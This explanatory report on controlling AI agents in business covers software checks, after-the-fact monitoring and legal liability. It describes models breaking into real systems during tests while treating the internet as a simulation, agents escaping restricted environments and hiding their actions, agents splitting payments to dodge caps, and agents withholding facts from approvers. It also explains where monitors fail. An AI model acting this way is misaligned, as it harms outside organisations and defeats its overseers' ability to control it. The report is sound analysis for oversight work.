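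The system would probably also take more staff time than the test suggests. More than half of the test cases contained a failure, while in a working business nearly every approval stays valid. If 1% of 10,000 approved actions a month became outdated, and the system needlessly held one sound action in fifteen, as it did in the test, staff would re-examine 100 outdated approvals and 660 sound ones. The true proportion could be far lower, but only a live trial would show it.

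The number of needless holds depends on the list of inputs. When Bhadane and colleagues treated every change in a case as relevant, five cases full of unrelated events produced 74 repeat decisions and five needless cancellations. With their hand-picked lists of relevant inputs, the same cases produced none. A company that picks its lists less carefully will either annoy its reviewers with needless holds or miss changes like the cancelled cabinets. Bhadane and colleagues concede that a rule nobody has encoded can't be enforced, which is essentially the critics' point.

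### Authorised steps, wrong result

An agent can also use current facts and pass every check, and still fail to do what the user wanted. Forrester's *Does Your ‘Agent Governance’ End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?* gives the example of a user who asks for the cheapest cloud hosting provider that meets the company's requirements. The agent finds that some providers are much harder to move to than others, and it starts to give more weight to speed. It recommends a provider that is quicker to set up but costs 40% more. The agent had permission for every action it took and every source it read.

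Limits on access can't prevent this, because the agent used its access properly. The case also counts against relying on written rules, because the user's request was itself a clear written instruction and the agent drifted from it during the task.

Since "cheapest" has an exact meaning, software could in principle compare the recommended price with the lowest price among the qualifying providers. But nobody is likely to write that program for a question that comes up once. A more practical safeguard is to require the agent to list all the qualifying providers in order of price. The user could then see the cheaper ones and decide whether a quick move was worth the 40% difference in price.

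Forrester, a research and advisory firm, describes four other ways in which permitted steps can add up to a bad result. An agent splits a $5,000 payment into five transfers of $1,000 to stay under a cap, as the purchasing agent could do with two $3,800 orders. Another looks up 200 customer records one at a time, which amounts to a bulk export that no employee is allowed to make. Five agents, each limited to one message a day, all write to the same customer. A running total kept outside the agents would catch these three problems, once someone has decided what to count. One type of product ties each payment to an invoice number and allows only one payment per invoice, however many transfers the agent attempts.

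In the remaining case, a person approves an action based on incomplete information. An agent needs a procurement manager's approval before choosing a vendor. It reports the vendor's low price, fast delivery and existing relationship with the company, but leaves out a pending lawsuit and a failed quality audit. The manager reasonably approves the vendor. The approval step worked as designed, and the log would record that a person made the decision.

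Bhadane and colleagues offer a partial answer to this. In their example from commercial insurance, a program finds three exceptions to the company's guidelines, and the agent summarises them as "one material issue". Their system stores the exceptions as facts and the summary as the agent's claim, so it can flag the mismatch for a reviewer. That works if the exceptions are already in the record. For the vendor, the approval form would have to take lawsuits and audit results directly from the company's files, and someone would have to think of including them.

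Forrester also reviews what vendors are building against these failures, and each approach has a drawback. A process that people map out in advance can't adapt to a new situation. A platform that plans the work and leaves the agent only to carry out the steps is easier to control, but it removes the reason for buying an agent. Software that inspects the agent's plan before the work starts helps only while the agent sticks to that plan. Products that watch for drift during a run come closest to the hosting case, since they can stop an agent whose behaviour departs from the usual pattern, but a one-off request may have no usual pattern. Forrester's cases are hypothetical, and it gives no figures on how often such failures happen.

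### What test would settle the question

The incidents don't supply rates, and Bhadane and colleagues compared two kinds of enforcement with each other rather than with written rules. Koch cites experiments that come somewhat closer to testing whether written rules are enough. In one, checking each step reduced harmful tool calls under attack by 65% on average, while the agents completed about 10% more of their harmless tasks. Another found that frontier models without special safeguards recognised fewer than 60% of high-risk actions on the web. A third found that a model's safe behaviour in text doesn't reliably carry over to its tool calls, so an agent that says it will respect a limit may still break it. Newer models have since overtaken the ones used in these experiments, and as Koch describes them, none of the experiments tested the same rule both as an instruction and as a software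 check.

Some arithmetic shows why the comparison is worth making. Take all the situations in which a forbidden action would help an agent finish its task. Suppose that the agent obeys a written rule in 98% of them, and that a software check recognises 90% of the forbidden actions. The instruction alone lets 2% through and the check alone lets 10% through, so a loosely fitting check can be worse than a sentence. If the two fail independently, using both lets through

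0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002, or 0.2%

Written rules and software limits may well not fail independently. In the Philadelphia test, an engineer working from the written list would have left the same gap in the software. If 1% of situations involve an action nobody thought of, and neither layer covers it, using both can't bring the failure rate below 1%.

A good experiment would give the same agent the same tasks under four conditions: no rule, a written rule, a software check, and both. It would run in a realistic copy of a company's systems, disconnected from the real ones. The tasks should include broken credentials, missing pages and requests that nobody could fulfil, because many known cases began with these. The people who write the rules and build the checks must not see the tasks beforehand. Otherwise they would cover every case, and the experiment would leave out the kind of failure that mattered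 in Philadelphia.

The rules should range from exact ones, such as approved vendors, to vague ones, such as fair ranking, with "don't pay much more than usual" in between. Reviewers who don't know which version they are reading would judge whether each run followed both the wording and the purpose of the rule. They would also record how many legitimate tasks failed, how much time people spent on approvals, and what the agent did after a block. If blocked agents often find a more harmful route, a check could work less well in practice than it appears from its log.

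The number of runs depends on the violation rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ that the experiment has to tell apart. With the usual statistical standards (a 5% chance of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), each version needs about

*n* ≈ 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

By this calculation, distinguishing a 1% rate from a 0.1% rate takes about 1,055 runs per version, or about 4,200 in all, for each type of rule. A large developer could do that in a day or so. It would have to repeat the experiment with each new model, because a model that follows instructions better may also be better at finding a way around a block.

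Engineers would be largely right if software checks clearly beat written rules on everything except fairness and similar judgements. The strongest evidence for their critics would be written rules working well on actions that nobody foresaw. Unlike a fixed check, a model can apply a rule's purpose to a new situation. The Cursor agent did this with its git rule, but a few minutes too late.

The furniture company can't wait for such an experiment, but it could run a small one. It could copy the ordering system for testing, switch off the $5,000 check in the copy, and replay 50 past requests that tempt the agent to overspend. Even if the agent kept to its written limit all 50 times, its true failure rate could be nearly 6%. A $40,000 order is at stake and the check takes a fraction of a second, so the company would do well to switch it back on.

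## Is it enough to find failures afterwards?

With its $5,000 check back on, the furniture company can stop an oversized order before sending it. The hinges for the discontinued cabinet cost $3,800 and the order broke no rules, so the company can find that mistake only by reviewing orders it has already sent.

People who favour checks before the action don't count discovering a failure afterwards as control. In Oswal and Cadeddu's terms, the company has only received a report. The company might be able to return the hinges, but if the agent had sent a confidential quote to a rival supplier, a later review couldn't undo the disclosure.

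Defenders of later review argue first that it avoids delay. Someone can read twenty finished orders on a Friday without holding any of them up, while a check before each order delays them all, including the large majority that are fine. A person reading a finished run may also notice a problem that no rule covers because nobody foresaw it. The company can then write a rule against it, so without later review its checks would hardly improve.

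Finding the first order for a discontinued cabinet is too late to prevent that order, but it can prevent the next fifty. Review is therefore more useful the sooner it happens.

### Anthropic's search of its own tests

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives detailed figures on failures that the company found late. Anthropic began searching after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, to find out whether Claude had also reached the internet from test environments that should have been sealed.

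In the tests, a model had to break into a mock system and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access. After a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the test environments, the models did have access, and several broke into real organisations' systems.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into an outside system |
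| April | The earliest of the incidents that Anthropic will report in July |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face attack |
| July 23 | Anthropic starts its search and stops all its cybersecurity evaluations |
| July 24 | Anthropic has identified three incidents among 141,006 runs |
| July 27 | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the affected organisations |
| July 30 | Anthropic publishes its first account |
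| August | Anthropic finds the January incident |
| September 9 | Anthropic publishes the results of a search of 481 million transcripts |

Anthropic found the three incidents about a day after it started looking. The earliest had gone unnoticed for 85 to 114 days, depending on when in April they happened. The transcripts had existed all along, but Anthropic searched them only after another company's disclosure prompted it to.

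The affected organisations didn't raise the alarm either. Anthropic had reached two of the three by the time it published, and neither had detected the activity. An operator can't rely on those its agent harms to complain. A supplier will probably call about a strange order, but a company may never find out that an agent copied its data.

The July search was also incomplete. Anthropic wanted to disclose quickly, so it had AI agents search the transcripts, and the agents missed a batch of runs with internet access. Staff came across the batch in August while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and has agreed to investigate the incidents. The batch included the January incident, which was by then six to eight months old.

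SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that the model in the January run tried to abandon its task, but a flaw in the test setup prevented it. Anthropic counted eight attempts to stop. The run ended only when the model had used up its computing budget. The repeated attempts would have been a fairly obvious sign to anyone watching live that something was wrong.

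Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, to Claude for review. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that almost no other developer could run a search this large. It also points out that companies must report incidents only once they know about them. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that US officials said in October they were now requiring AI companies to notify affected parties. A company that never searches its records will know of few incidents that require notification.

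Smaller operators have less to search. At 500 actions a day, the furniture company's purchasing agent produces about 182,500 records a year, which an ordinary computer could scan overnight. It would be harder for the company to know what to look for.

None of these numbers measures how often a customer's agent, such as a purchasing agent, would fail. The July incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs, or one in 23,501, but the models were instructed to attack something and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on released models. All four incidents also happened in environments from the same partner. The incidents do show how long a failure can stay hidden even when the records are complete.

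### What a second look changed

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models. It relied heavily on the models' written reasoning, which often described the real internet as part of a simulation.

By September, Anthropic had read the transcripts more closely and rerun the models from chosen points with altered evidence. Claude Mythos 5 hardly changed its behavior when given clearer evidence that its surroundings were real, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and partly to recklessness in pursuing a task. It also says its July claims about what Claude believed were too strong.

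If Anthropic had stopped at its first diagnosis, it might have sealed the network without changing the model's behaviour. It used the transcripts to correct that diagnosis, which would have been much harder with only a list of blocked actions.

Through the review, Anthropic also found that it had never run a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It has since built simulated versions. In one, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for the newer Mythos 5.1. An automated tester was trying to provoke the models, so both rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed environment. Anthropic learned that it needed this test only after real incidents, which is good evidence that review catches problems nobody foresaw.

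### From sampling transcripts to blocking actions

Before July, Anthropic monitored some of its riskiest evaluations live, but generally it ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the replacement, a classifier that checks whether a model is aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape from it or unexpectedly getting internet access. When it flags an action, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

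Anthropic built a similar classifier for higher-risk training environments, with changes intended to avoid teaching models to evade it. It also extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of agents. The company had relied on reviewing samples afterwards and missed four incidents, so it chose to block the most dangerous actions and review more of the rest.

It now asks outside testers using models with reduced safeguards to confirm before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, and to check that the task has a solution. It also asks them to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than tell the model it has no access. The furniture company could do the same. If an administrator raises the order limit, "You can't place orders above $5,000" becomes false and leaves the agent with no rule, whereas the instruction "Don't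 place orders above $5,000" still applies.

Anthropic ran two of its existing monitors on the three incidents from July to see what the monitors would have done. The automatic reviewer in Claude Code judges actions before they run, and the other monitor reads transcripts afterwards.

| Model in the incident | Actions the automatic reviewer would have blocked | What the later monitor would have done |
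|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | Probably missed the incident, flagging about 1% of actions |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | Caught it, flagging about 50% of actions during the attack |
| Internal research model | 7% | Caught it, probably only because the model wrote about the harm it had caused |

Each monitor did badly on an incident that the other handled better, so judging an action early doesn't by itself make a monitor better at recognising harm. Because of Mythos 5's reasoning, the later monitor judged that the environment was simulated and the activity therefore permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of actions. A person reviewing the purchasing agent's orders should likewise look at the order and the vendor's record before reading the agent's explanation.

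The new blocking classifier reliably catches the behaviour in these incidents, but Anthropic built it after studying them. A check can also be switched off without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant for internal use disabled filters on conversations with about 50,000 outside contractors. The same setting turned off the logging, so finding the unfiltered conversations later required going back to the raw transcripts.

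If the purchasing agent's $5,000 check failed in this way, orders would go through as usual and every dashboard would look normal. The company would need a separate record, such as its suppliers' invoices, to notice the failure. Monitoring after the fact can also have gaps. Diario TI reports that in October 2026 METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, published a summary of gaps they had found in the version of OpenAI's internal agent monitoring in place up to July 21.

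### Harm before discovery

A simple model helps to decide where a delay matters. Let *n* be the number of failures per day, *t* the days until someone discovers and stops them, *h* the harm from each failure, and *u* the share of the harm that someone can undo. The harm before discovery is then

*H* = *n* × *t* × *h* × (1 − *u*)

Suppose the purchasing agent starts attaching one supplier's confidential quote to its emails to other suppliers. It sends 40 such emails a day, each costs the company $500 in lost bargaining power, and nobody can take them back. If the company finds out at the end of the month, the harm is

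40 × 30 × $500 × (1 − 0) = $600,000

If an alarm leads someone to stop the agent within an hour of an eight-hour day, the harm is $2,500.

Now suppose the agent files two invoices a day under the wrong department. Each would cost $20 if nobody corrected it, and the bookkeeper can undo 90% of that. After a month, the harm is

2 × 30 × $20 × (1 − 0.9) = $120

If the agent files 60 invoices a day and a person spends a minute checking each one first, the checks take 30 hours a month. At $40 an hour they cost $1,200, ten times the harm they prevent, so here it is better to check the accounts once a month than to try to stop every error in time.

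The leaked quotes justify a check on outgoing emails. If the check catches 90% of the leaked quotes, four a day still get through and do $60,000 of harm over a month. Adding the one-hour alarm reduces that to $250. So when failures are frequent and expensive, later review can prevent a lot of harm even after a good prior check.

The formula treats *u* as fixed, but the share that someone can undo shrinks with time. If the hinge supplier accepts returns for 14 days, the company can recover nearly everything on day 10 and perhaps nothing on day 30. A deletion that Railway can reverse for 48 hours is permanent for a customer who checks the logs once a week. Review works for reversible actions only if it happens while someone can still reverse them.

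The formula also assumes a steady stream of small failures. The PocketOS deletion was a single action that took nine seconds. Discovery can't prevent the first failure, so a faster alarm would have made little difference to the deletion itself. The company needed a way to block the request or a way to undo it, and Railway's 48-hour delay now provides the second.

Some failures spread so quickly that an hour is a long time to leave them undetected, though a misfiled invoice could wait much longer. In one of the July incidents, Claude published a harmful package in a public software library. The library's security system removed it after about an hour, but 15 outside systems had already run it.

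Missed failures lengthen the delay as well. If a daily review has a chance *m* of missing a continuing problem, and each day's result is independent, the average number of reviews needed to find it is

1 / (1 − *m*)

A daily review that misses 20% of problems takes 1.25 days on average to find a given problem, while one that misses 90% takes ten days. These averages assume that each day's result is independent of the last, which may not be true. A monitor that accepts an agent's excuse on Monday will probably accept it on Tuesday, so the company could run the monitor for months without finding the problem.

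### Alarms that come in time for the next step

An alarm that comes too late to stop an agent's first harmful action can still give operators time to stop the next one. When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face attack, its alarm came too late to prevent the agents' escape. But The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the alarm came more than 30 hours before the point when the agents breached Hugging Face in the real incident, and OpenAI believes its staff would have had time to stop them.

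OpenAI has been shortening the interval between an action and its review. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) described a system that examined internal coding agents' sessions after they ended. NDTV Profit reports that by October OpenAI was checking these agents at the end of each turn and whenever they summarised their earlier work. It was moving towards checks no more than 30 minutes apart. Both versions review actions afterwards, but the change is substantial because an agent could do a great deal in a ten-hour session that is reviewed only at the end.

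Someone also has to respond to an alarm. According to Diario TI, the most urgent alerts usually reach OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes, and OpenAI is working on a safeguard that pauses activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. The furniture company could similarly use the outbox that holds its purchase orders, so that if the monitor flagged an order on a Saturday, the outbox would hold that vendor's orders until someone looked at them on Monday. Some hinges might arrive late, but nobody would have to answer alarms all weekend.

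### Which actions need a check first

For the purchasing agent, the choice could look like this.

| Action | What the company can undo | When to check |
|---|---|---|
| Send money to a new bank account | Little, once the money has moved | Before every payment |
| Email a confidential document outside the company | Nothing | Before sending |
| Change the log or switch off the monitor | Possibly nothing, since the evidence may be gone | Block it outright |
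| Delete a vendor's record | Everything for 30 days, if the system only hides it | Weekly review |
| Order up to $5,000 from an approved vendor | Most of it, if the supplier accepts returns for 14 days | Automatic limits first, then weekly review |
| File an invoice | Nearly everything | Monthly sample |

An action needs a check beforehand if a single failure could do more harm than the company can accept and nobody could undo it in time. This includes payments and actions involving confidential documents. It also includes changes an agent makes to its own log, which do no direct harm but can delay the discovery of failures indefinitely.

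The company should be more cautious about harm to outsiders than the formula suggests. It may never learn how much harm there was, as with the two organisations that hadn't noticed Claude's intrusion, and it will be tempted to enter too low a number. If the agent handled applicants' personal data, the company should check the agent's output before it goes out, even if the expected cost to the company is small.

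Reviewing actions afterwards is enough if they do limited harm and can still be reversed at the next review. Someone has to do the review on schedule, using records the agent can't edit. A company that never reads its logs would be better off with crude limits that block some legitimate orders.

The hard cases are in between, such as the ordinary order below $5,000. Whether weekly review is safe there depends on how quickly monitors find failures and how many they miss, and developers have published little about either. OpenAI has given delays for one live case and one replay, but Diario TI notes that OpenAI's account of the system gives no numerical detection rates. Delays can be measured only for failures that someone eventually found, so published figures will tend to understate how long failures stay hidden.

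Companies could estimate their misses by having two reviewers search the same records separately. Suppose that one finds 8 failures in 1,000 runs, the other finds 10, and 5 appear on both lists. If the reviewers work independently, the total number of failures is about

8 × 10 / 5 = 16

Together the two reviewers have found 13 different failures, so about three remain. The estimate will be too low if both overlook the same kinds of failure, as two copies of one model might. Planting known failures in the records would help test for this, but only for the kinds of failure that someone thought to plant.

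The published figures would be useful to operators only if they separated kinds of action and gave the times from failure to alarm and from alarm to someone stopping the agent. If monitors missed one failure in a hundred and usually led to a stop within minutes, operators could safely leave most reversible actions to later review. But if delays of three months were typical, the hinge supplier's 14-day return period would have ended long before anyone looked at the order.

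## Who answers for what an agent does?

A furniture company's agent ordered 2,000 hinges for $3,800, but the supplier's system counted in boxes of ten, so the supplier sent 20,000 and now wants $38,000. Someone has to bear the extra $34,200, and the supplier's 14-day return period may be over by the time the company finds the hinges in its warehouse.

### Three meanings of ownership

Inside the company, the head of purchasing is the agent's named owner and has to explain the bill to the finance director, but she may have had no way to prevent the mistake. For example, if the ordering tool that came with the product has a field for quantity but none for units, only the product's maker can add the missing field.

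The law may make yet another party pay. The order went out in the furniture company's name. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which lets programs form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions, so the company can't avoid the bill by showing that nobody read the order. Its better argument is that the $3,800 price suggests an order for 2,000 single hinges. If a court accepted this, the supplier would probably bear the loss.

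| What goes wrong | Named owner | Best placed to prevent it | Likely to pay first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ordering tool has no field for units | Head of purchasing | The product's maker | The furniture company, or the supplier if the price argument works |
| A trainee uses the agent to spend more than his own limit | Head of purchasing | The IT department, which set up the agent's account | The furniture company |
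| A hidden instruction in an email makes the agent leak a supplier's quote | Head of purchasing | The developer and the IT department, each in part | The furniture company, if it promised to keep the quote secret |

A company that blames the named owner for all three will soon have trouble finding people willing to own agents.

### Four views of responsibility

One view is that the operator should answer for what an agent does, because it chose to deploy the agent and benefits from it. A supplier can then claim against a company it already knows, without working out who trained the model. But a small operator can't inspect or correct the model, so making the operator pay won't necessarily make the agent safer.

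Others would hold the developer or product maker responsible, since its decisions shape what the agent does for every customer and one fix can protect thousands. The main objection is that operators decide what the agent can access, so the same model may be harmless in one company and dangerous in another. A developer that had to pay for all its customers' mistakes would also want to monitor and restrict what they do.

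The argument for holding an infrastructure provider responsible, such as a bank or database host, is that it accepted the action and had the last chance to stop it. A delay or confirmation step on the provider's side also applies to every agent, whoever made it. The founder of PocketOS blamed the company's database host partly on these grounds. Providers can answer that valid credentials exist so that they don't have to question each request. If they did question each one, they would refuse some that customers intended, because they know less than anyone else involved about what a customer intended.

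The remaining view is that responsibility follows control, so each party pays for what it could have prevented at reasonable cost. The American judge Learned Hand put this idea into a formula in a 1947 negligence case. A party is careless if the burden *B* of a precaution is smaller than the probability *P* of the harm times the loss *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose the product has 1,000 customers, and each has a 1% chance per year of a units mistake that costs $34,200. The expected loss, *P* × *L*, is $342 a year for each customer. Phoning suppliers to confirm the units might cost $500 in staff time, so a customer who doesn't phone isn't careless. Across all customers, the expected loss is $342,000 a year. The maker could prevent it by adding a field, at a one-time cost of perhaps $20,000, so on these numbers the maker should pay.

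Nobody has such exact numbers before a trial, and several parties usually have some control. The supplier could spend more on lawyers than the hinges are worth. Tying responsibility to control can also reward ignorance, because a company that doesn't monitor its agents can argue that it never had a chance to step in.

### The Air Canada ruling

In an early case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (February 2024), a small claims tribunal in British Columbia held the operator responsible for what its chatbot told a customer. Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the discount within 90 days. Air Canada didn't allow claims after travel and refused to refund the difference.

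Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the idea. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and ordered it to pay the customer about C$812, including interest and fees.

The decision doesn't bind other courts. It concerned a chatbot that only gave information, and the tribunal did not consider whether the software's maker should share the loss. A better log of the conversation would have made no difference, since Moffatt had a screenshot. Records of how Air Canada had tested the chatbot might have helped its defence, because the tribunal was judging whether the airline took reasonable care. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked.

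### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Air Canada ran the chatbot on its own website. Responsibility is harder to place when a customer brings another company's agent to a shop that doesn't want it. Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity, has an assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 31, 2025 | Amazon sends Perplexity a letter demanding that it stop |
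| November 2025 | Amazon sues |
| March 9, 2026 | A district judge bars the assistant from Amazon accounts |
| August 4 | The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cancels that order |
| September 10 | The Ninth Circuit leaves its ruling in place |
| September 21 | Amazon files an amended complaint |

Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and on a similar California law. Under the federal law, a company can sue someone who intentionally accesses its computers without authorisation and causes at least $5,000 of loss in a year. Comet's users had authorised the assistant's access, but Amazon had not. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the district judge followed an earlier ruling against Power Ventures, a company that kept entering Facebook accounts with the users' consent after Facebook objected.

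The Ninth Circuit reached the opposite result because of how Comet works. The browser runs on the user's computer and loads Amazon's pages itself (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. On the evidence before the court, Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's. The court therefore held that the user accesses Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool.

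Stockopedia reports that one of the judges asked at the June hearing, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" The court avoided having to answer by treating the assistant as a tool.

The ruling is narrow. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court as saying it was not deciding whether Perplexity could be liable in other contexts, including tort (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence). The court added that Amazon could still control access through its terms of service. In comments on the same post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against the users. He also expects courts to look closely at what makers do for their users, and thinks a maker that does enough will become the responsible party, though nobody has yet defined how much is enough.

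The maker's legal position could therefore depend on where the browser runs. If the purchasing agent's maker ran it on its own servers, those servers would contact the supplier's website directly, and the maker could rely less on the Perplexity ruling, even though the buyer would have typed the same request and had no more control over the agent. The browser's location would be a strange basis for assigning responsibility in general, but the court was interpreting one word in a 1986 law.

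Technical records could change the outcome of this case. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon's amended complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what its own servers did. If server logs showed that Perplexity's machines had communicated directly with Amazon's, the August ruling would lose its main factual basis. Amazon has not yet proved its accusation.

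At a November hearing in Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, the judge indicated that at least one claim about the conduct of Perplexity's employees might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reported on December 1 that the judge had trimmed the lawsuit but allowed claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed.

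### The suit over the Hugging Face attack

Perplexity could point to users who had asked for each purchase, but OpenAI cannot point to an outside user in the Hugging Face case, because its agents broke in during the company's own cybersecurity test in July 2026. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* summarises findings by METR and Redwood Research that the agents also tried to hide what they had done.

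Hugging Face has not sued OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive said the company lacked the time and resources for a legal fight and instead asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing, according to Playtech's Romanian report *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face*. A court may therefore never decide who is liable, even when the victim knows who harmed it.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit that the agents did not attack, filed the suit on September 29. LASST is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law and says it was harmed because it had to divert resources to educating regulators and the public about the incident. In a 2023 case brought by the California Medical Association, California's Supreme Court accepted diverted staff time as a basis for suing. OpenAI can still argue that educating people about AI is part of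 LASST's normal work.

LASST wants a court order barring OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers, or causing such access, without authorisation. It argues that OpenAI employees or officers caused the Hugging Face break-in knowingly or through "willful blindness", meaning they deliberately avoided the truth (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The complaint cites OpenAI's decisions to switch off the agents' cyber guardrails and give them tasks they couldn't solve as intended. OpenAI calls the break-in a serious incident and the lawsuit "completely without merit".

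OpenAI trained the models and ran the test, so it is the responsible party under the operator, developer and control views alike. The case may show whether existing law covers a company whose agents broke into a system that nobody had told them to attack, but it won't show which view should prevail when the parties differ. The California court doesn't have to follow a federal court's reading of California law, but if it adopted the Ninth Circuit's idea that an agent is a tool, OpenAI would be the obvious user of that tool. LASST would still have to show that OpenAI knew enough.

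More detail about the agents' actions would probably add little, because OpenAI has already acknowledged the attack. Records of what its staff knew would be more useful, such as internal messages, earlier alerts and the decision to turn off the guardrails. The monitors OpenAI uses now were not running during the attack. If a court treated the lack of an alarm as proof that a company didn't know, companies would have a reason to monitor less. The rule on wilful blindness only partly solves this, because it covers people who suspected a problem and avoided checking, but not those who never thought to check.

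### California's law on autonomous AI

OpenAI may also be unable to argue that the agents acted on their own. Lotz notes that California's governor signed a law in 2025 to stop defendants from escaping liability that way. The law, AB 316, took effect on January 1, 2026, and covers anyone sued over harm allegedly caused by an AI system they developed, modified or used.

AB 316 rules out much the same argument Air Canada tried, but it doesn't assign the loss to anyone. A defendant can still argue that it didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it or that another party was at fault. In a California lawsuit over the hinges, the furniture company could blame the agent's maker but not the agent itself. The maker could reply that the furniture company should have set a limit on quantities.

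### The EU's product liability rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, comes closest to the view that the maker should answer for what an agent does. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so a person harmed by a defect can claim compensation from the maker without proving carelessness. The directive covers products that reach the market or enter service after December 9, 2026, the deadline for member states to put it into national law.

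The manufacturer remains liable for defects caused by its own later updates. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, takes on a manufacturer's liability. An operator that rebuilds a purchased agent could therefore take on this liability, though courts will have to decide how much rebuilding that requires.

Records matter more under this directive than in the cases above. If the injured person presents a plausible claim, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. If the maker doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective. A maker may therefore lose a case because it kept no usable log. A maker also can't use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to the injured person.

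None of this would help the furniture company with its hinges, because only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damaged property or lost data. The directive excludes property used only for work, data used for professional purposes, and purely financial losses such as the cost of an unwanted order. Someone whose personal agent permanently erased the family photographs might have a claim, but a company like PocketOS could not claim for its customers' lost reservations.

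The European Commission proposed a second directive that would have made it easier to sue over careless use of AI, but withdrew it in 2025. Claims against a careless operator therefore still depend mostly on each country's law.

### How contracts shift the loss

Between two businesses, the contract often decides who bears the loss. Software makers commonly limit their liability to the fees a customer paid over the previous year. Under such a limit, if the furniture company pays $6,000 a year for the agent, it could recover at most $6,000 of the $34,200 and would bear the other $28,200, even though only the maker could correct the fault.

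A cap doesn't always remove the maker's reason to correct the fault. With 1,000 customers and a 1% chance of the mistake, the maker can expect ten claims a year, or $60,000 under the cap. It would still save money by spending $20,000 on a field for units. But if the repair cost $100,000 a year, the maker would save money by paying the claims instead, even though its customers would lose $342,000. If the contract excluded all liability, the maker's only reasons to act would be complaints and lost sales.

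Makers have a reasonable defence of these caps. They don't know whether a customer will use the agent to buy hinges or aircraft engines. The customer does know, and can restrict the agent or buy insurance. This defence is convincing when the customer gave the agent too much access, but much less so when the ordering tool came without a necessary field.

Contracts can also leave individuals with the risk. In its letter to Perplexity, Amazon (2025) complained that Perplexity's terms gave Perplexity broad rights to collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for data security. Amazon was about to sue and had an incentive to read those terms harshly. Amazon's own terms also put a burden on shoppers.

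In September 2026 Amazon blocked Muse, a shopping agent made by Meta, for violating its Conditions of Use. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026) points out that those conditions bind the shopper, not Meta. Yet Amazon objected to Meta's design decisions, such as Muse not identifying itself and appearing to store customers' credentials. Meta says Muse can't see passwords. The shopper could breach the contract because of how Meta designed the agent. Amazon's ordinary logs might not show that an agent was involved, because Muse's browsing appears as the user's own activity.

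So contracts can place a loss on the party least able to prevent it, though a few disputed examples don't show how often this happens. A contract also binds only the parties that agreed to it. The hinge supplier never accepted the cap between the furniture company and the product's maker, so the cap doesn't reduce what the supplier can claim from the furniture company.

### Rulings and rules that would settle more

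An appeals court decision on negligence would help operators more than another ruling on hacking, because the court would have to say what reasonable care means for someone who makes or runs an agent. It might decide, for instance, that a company is careless if it leaves out a spending check that costs almost nothing, or that a maker is careless if its ordering tool has no field for units. The Ninth Circuit expressly left such claims open.

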